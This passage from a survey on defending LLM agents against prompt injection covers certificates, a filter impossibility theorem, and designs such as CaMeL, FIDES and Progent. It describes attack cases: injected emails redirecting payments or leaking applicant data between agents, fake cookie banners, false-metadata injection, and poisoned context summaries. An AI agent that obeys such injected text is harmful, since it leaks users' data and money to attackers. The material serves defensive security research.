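Zhou and colleagues also point out that smoothing needs many runs per prompt and applies mostly to classification. Votes for "refuse" or "comply" are easy to count, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among a thousand different essays.

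### Attacks outside the perturbation set

A paraphrase defeats all of these text certificates. Rewording a forbidden request, or rewriting it as a scene from a novel, may change every token, so erase-and-check cannot recover the original request by deleting tokens from the new prompt. Nasr and colleagues' search attack had a language model rewrite its candidates freely, so certificates based on token counts would have covered few of its successes.

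The sentence classifiers in the verification contest come closer to covering paraphrases. Their developers generated many rewordings of each sentence and converted each rewording into 30 numbers. The verifiers then had to check every point in the smallest box containing them all. The winner proved 418 of these boxes safe. But a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

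Nobody has a mathematical description of all sentences that mean the same thing, so a verifier has no complete set to check, and more computing power would not solve this problem. A certificate can also be just as strong for a wrong answer as for a right one. If a filter classifies a harmful request as harmless, smoothing may prove that it will still do so when the request is changed slightly.

### Why some filters cannot work

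Ball and others (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that for some models no efficient external filter can catch every harmful prompt. In their argument, an attacker uses cryptography to disguise a harmful request as a puzzle that the model can solve but a filter with much less computing power cannot. The filter cannot distinguish the disguised request from a harmless prompt, so it must either allow both or block both. Ball and others prove a similar result for filters that check a model's output.

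The result assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe, that the filter has substantially less computing power than the model, and that the model can and will decode the request and act on it. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and a particular chatbot may not be one of them. A chatbot that fails to solve the puzzle, or refuses once it has read the hidden request, does not fit the construction.

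These conditions leave room for better defences. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the same puzzles, but it would need much more computation than a weaker one. Ball and others conclude that safety has to involve the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's final classifier system reads the chatbot's own activations, so the theorem does not rule it out, although nobody has proved that the probe works against every attack.

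The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a low-compute filter will stop every attacker. There is still reason to expect such filters to stop many attackers, because the puzzle also makes the attack harder. In Anthropic's tests, encoded requests made Claude Opus 4 considerably less capable. A filter could also block all text that it cannot read, but this would stop legitimate work with code, compressed data and encryption, and the disguised prompts in the theorem need not look unusual.

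## Agent designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Training and filters make an agent less likely to follow a hidden instruction. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow one and tries to prevent harm when it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software around the model enforces this rule, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

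An agent built this way cannot do every task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents based on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which kinds of useful agents can.

### One request in CaMeL

The best-known design is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025). It develops Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

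Suppose a user asks the agent to find the new accountant's address in this morning's emails and send her the budget. The privileged model might write:

```
emails  = read_emails("this morning")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", emails)
budget  = find_file("budget")
send_email(address, budget)
```

1. The privileged model writes the whole program before the agent opens any email.
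2. The interpreter fetches the emails and stores them. The privileged model never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the emails.
4. The interpreter finds the budget, whose tag lists the people who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the action, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

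Suppose an attacker wrote one of the emails. A hidden instruction to delete the inbox has no effect, because the program contains no deletion and the quarantined model cannot add one. Under this property, called control-flow integrity, the user's request determines which actions can run and under what conditions, and untrusted text can only influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

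The attacker could also trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of the accountant's. The program would then run as written but send the budget to the wrong person, which is why CaMeL also needs the tags. If the policy allows the file to go only to people on the file's list of readers, the interpreter blocks the email. But a new accountant may not be on the list, in which case the policy would also block the legitimate request until the user approved it. If anyone may read the budget, the policy lets the email go to the attacker, which leaks no secret but means the accountant never gets the file.

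CaMeL checks a policy only when an action is about to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it starts, which can enforce rules such as "close every incident ticket that you open". If a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the system can detect this before the program starts and prompt the privileged model for a better plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

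### What the protection costs

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The loss of seven percentage points in task completion is moderate and may shrink as models get better at writing programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that a related design reduced performance less for more capable models.

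AgentDojo suits CaMeL, however, because its tools have clear names and return structured results. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that look at a screen and click on it. The privileged model must write its program without seeing the screen, so it has to anticipate cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

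Policies are also harder to write for such an agent. An action called "send email" always means the same thing, but a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file.

### Labels instead of a fixed program

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a design from Microsoft in which the model still chooses one action at a time. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data and carrying them along whenever a program copies or combines the data. In FIDES, an integrity label marks each item as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists its permitted readers. Anything that the agent derives from two items x and y is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

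readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read an email thread, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if it based the decision on trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read all of it.

An ordinary agent could do little under these rules, because every decision it makes after reading one untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a variable name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text.

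Sometimes the next action depends on the hidden text, for example when a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The quarantined model can then return only "yes" or "no". An attacker may be able to change the answer, but one bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy can reasonably accept it. But the meeting details still come from the email, so an attacker could add a bogus meeting.

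In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, none succeeded with its policies on and 21 succeeded with them off, so hiding text alone did not stop every injection. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacked, and its last column is the unweighted average of the four settings. These tests did not use the restriction to yes-or-no answers.

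| Agent | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Team chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But a company that replaced an unprotected agent with FIDES would see task completion fall by 34 points. The stronger model o1 used the variables more skilfully, which raised FIDES's lead under the policies to 16 points. Both models are now old, so the loss with current models could be considerably smaller.

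A better model cannot complete every task, because the policies are designed to block some of them. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on something the agent has to read first. If a user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in an untrusted file, FIDES blocks the payment.

The confidentiality guarantee covers information the agent passes on directly, but not what an outsider can infer from its behaviour. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret sales figure is negative, the supplier can infer from the email's arrival that the figure is negative. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter guarantee impractical because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after it read anything confidential.

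### Six patterns for narrower agents

An agent that does only a few jobs may not need a general system of labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six simpler designs for such agents and apply them to ten examples, ranging from a customer service chatbot to a coding agent.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it rules out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot influence the agent | Rules out any request that is not on the list |
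| Plan, then execute: the model lists its actions before reading anything | Untrusted text cannot add an action | Rules out tasks where one result determines the next action; text can still alter an email's contents |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only "yes" or "no" | A malicious document affects only its own result | Rules out tasks that cannot be split up by document |
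| Dual LLM: the planning model handles untrusted text only through variable names | The planning model never reads an injection | Rules out plans that depend on the text itself; the text can still distort the quarantined model's answers |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add a step to the program | Rules out tasks whose steps are only known after reading; text can still alter the values |
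| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | An injection in the prompt cannot shape the reply | Rules out replies that depend on the prompt's exact wording |

An email assistant loses little usefulness by fixing its plan in advance, because a stranger's email should rarely determine what it does next. The same pattern is less reliable for an assistant that tidies files. Even if the assistant commits to using only "find" and "move", an injection might cause it to find confidential files and move them to a public folder. In a safer version, a separate model assigns each file to one of a few categories, so a malicious file can at worst end up in the wrong place.

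### False content, wrong labels and tired users

None of these designs stops an attacker from putting false information into an agent's output. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's emails, an injected passage can still make the summary false. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly do not aim to prevent this. The omission matters more when people act on an agent's output without checking it.

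False data can also lead to harmful actions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for trustworthy background information, such as the name of a comment's author. The text contains no instruction. Some defences failed against at most 0.7% of injected instructions but up to 50% of these attacks. Coding and browser agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had such weaknesses, and all three companies acknowledged the researchers' reports.

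Separating the user's instructions from everything else does not solve this problem, because an email's sender name and body are both data, even though the mail service verifies the name and a stranger writes the body. Labelling each field separately, as FIDES can, should help if the agent's software keeps the fields apart until the policy check.

An attacker can exploit a fixed program in a similar way. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program contained a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. The privileged model had planned that click, so control-flow integrity did not prevent it.

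Someone has to label which data to trust. Most systems trust whatever the user enters, but people paste in text from web pages and emails, which may contain injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

**Several agents.** Data can lose its label when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an experiment in which a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and had a third agent send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL, and the database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the instruction, in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request as if a user had typed it. The third agent's privileged model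 read the instruction and added a step that emailed the details to an outsider.

The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. Despite the 0.2% rate, using CaMeL in each agent without the separate channel no longer guaranteed that the whole system was safe.

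**Approvals.** When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, the system usually asks the user to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person may miss confidential data that an injection has hidden in an outgoing email. In the accountant example, the user would have to notice that the address on the screen belonged to someone else.

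### Tests by attackers who know the design

Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have mostly tested these designs on fixed sets of attacks. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in such tests. With these designs, however, an attacker must do more than fool a detector, because the harmful action also has to satisfy a rule that ordinary software enforces.

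Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted tools and inputs. *AutoDojo* (2026) explains that the check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list from the user's request and updates it as the agent works. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised.

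| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workplace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often against Progent than the standard one, but this is weak evidence that Progent would resist a determined attacker. The adaptive attack's milder wording was possibly also less persuasive to the agent. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which ignored every injection in the workplace setting even without a defence. Without that setting, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The researchers tried only one attack template and eight user tasks per setting. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools on this kind of defence.

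In these tests, the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45% to 27% with Progent, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls.

Other results conflict on how well defences outside the model work. *AutoDojo*, which adapts its attacks to each defence, found them to be the most robust kind, according to Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. But *INFUSE*, which tested each set-up on 200 combinations of attack and task, found no clear benefit from Progent or a CaMeL-style control for agents that work through a command line. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with usable data. *INFUSE* used its own adaptations of both defences and limits its conclusion to those versions. One possible explanation for the lack of clear benefit is that a single command-line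 tool can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use it is barely restricted.

### A definition that a computer can check

To prove that an agent is secure, researchers first have to define what counts as a leak. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times reveals part of the calendar, as the user intended.

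Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same software checks, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Slightly simplified, the real agent is secure if the following holds for any two possible values s and s′ of the user's secret:

if some email e makes view(s, e) ≠ view(s′, e) for the real agent,

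then some email e′ makes view(s, e′) ≠ view(s′, e′) for the reference agent

Here view(s, e) is everything the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attacker sends e. An injection must not reveal anything the attacker could not have learned from the reference agent, which ignores injections. The instruction "send your calendar" passes this test if the reference agent would have sent the same reply to a genuine meeting request. An instruction to include a password reset code fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

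The main theorem shows that a plan is secure under this definition if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. This restriction, called a fence, works whichever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The fence must also come early enough. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection can make it send the secret before the fence takes effect. The drawback is that the agent can't reply to the email it has just read.

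User approval offers a way round this, but it should cover the exact text of the message. If the user only approves sending one email, an injected instruction can use that approval to send a different email before the real one goes out. Even when the exact text is approved, an attacker who can time the agent's messages may still learn whether a secret is identical to that text, but this is a much smaller leak.

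Dongol checked the theory with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and used it to prove or refute the security of 25 small example agents. The results cover only leaks, so they don't apply to an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything. They also exclude groups of agents, and tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Nor do they cover agents that choose every action as they go along, because these have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. A system that blocks every action is secure by this definition, so usefulness needs a separate test.

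### When an agent summarises its own history

When the conversation in a long task becomes too long for a model to process, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues studied how this affects defences such as Progent, which derive permissions from the user's latest message.

In one study of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted all 1,108 recorded automatic summaries as if the user had written them. A summary may repeat text from an attacker's document, and a permission system that reads the summary will treat that text as the user's wishes.

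Progent normally sets permissions once per session, but with that setting the agent completed only 12% of later tasks. Fei and colleagues therefore had it set new permissions for each request, which raised the completion rate to 68% but made the permissions depend on the summaries. In one test, the user had already said which account should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. The user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, but permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

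The models that wrote the summaries often flagged injected instructions, but rarely flagged a false account number. Fei and colleagues proved that this weakness is partly unavoidable. Let p_L be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. If the system sees only text, with no proof of who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ d

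where d measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of record apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If d is 0.2 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must also accept at least 75% of forgeries. If a forgery looks exactly like a real invoice, d is 0 and no model, however capable, can do better.

They solve this by storing the user's messages word for word, with a cryptographic code added on arrival, and deriving permissions only from those messages. The agent can still read the summary. In 40 attacked test runs, no harmful action succeeded, and the system also withstood eight adaptive attacks by the researchers themselves. It helps less when a user asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice gives, because then somebody has to authenticate the invoice.

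These experiments used a research version of Progent attached to recorded or simulated sessions. They do not show that anyone has stolen money or data from users of Claude Code or Codex in this way.

### Use in products

Little public evidence shows which products use these designs, and it is unclear whether any widely used assistant runs CaMeL or the full version of FIDES. Fei and colleagues report that some deployed agents have a reviewer that compares each action with the user's messages. This design resembles Progent more than CaMeL, because the main model still reads untrusted text. OpenAI has also added a filter to Codex that is simpler than the researchers' solution. Old messages replayed by an attacker got past the researchers' reconstruction of this filter.

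Choi and colleagues attacked Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and several browser agents, and concluded that current agents do not isolate trusted from untrusted data.

The engineering work required probably explains part of the slow adoption. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a developer has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL and replace its planning software to use FIDES, but can run Progent in front of an existing agent without changing it. Developers of narrow agents have an easier choice. For example, a customer service chatbot that only looks up orders and links to account settings can use a fixed list of actions and lose little functionality.
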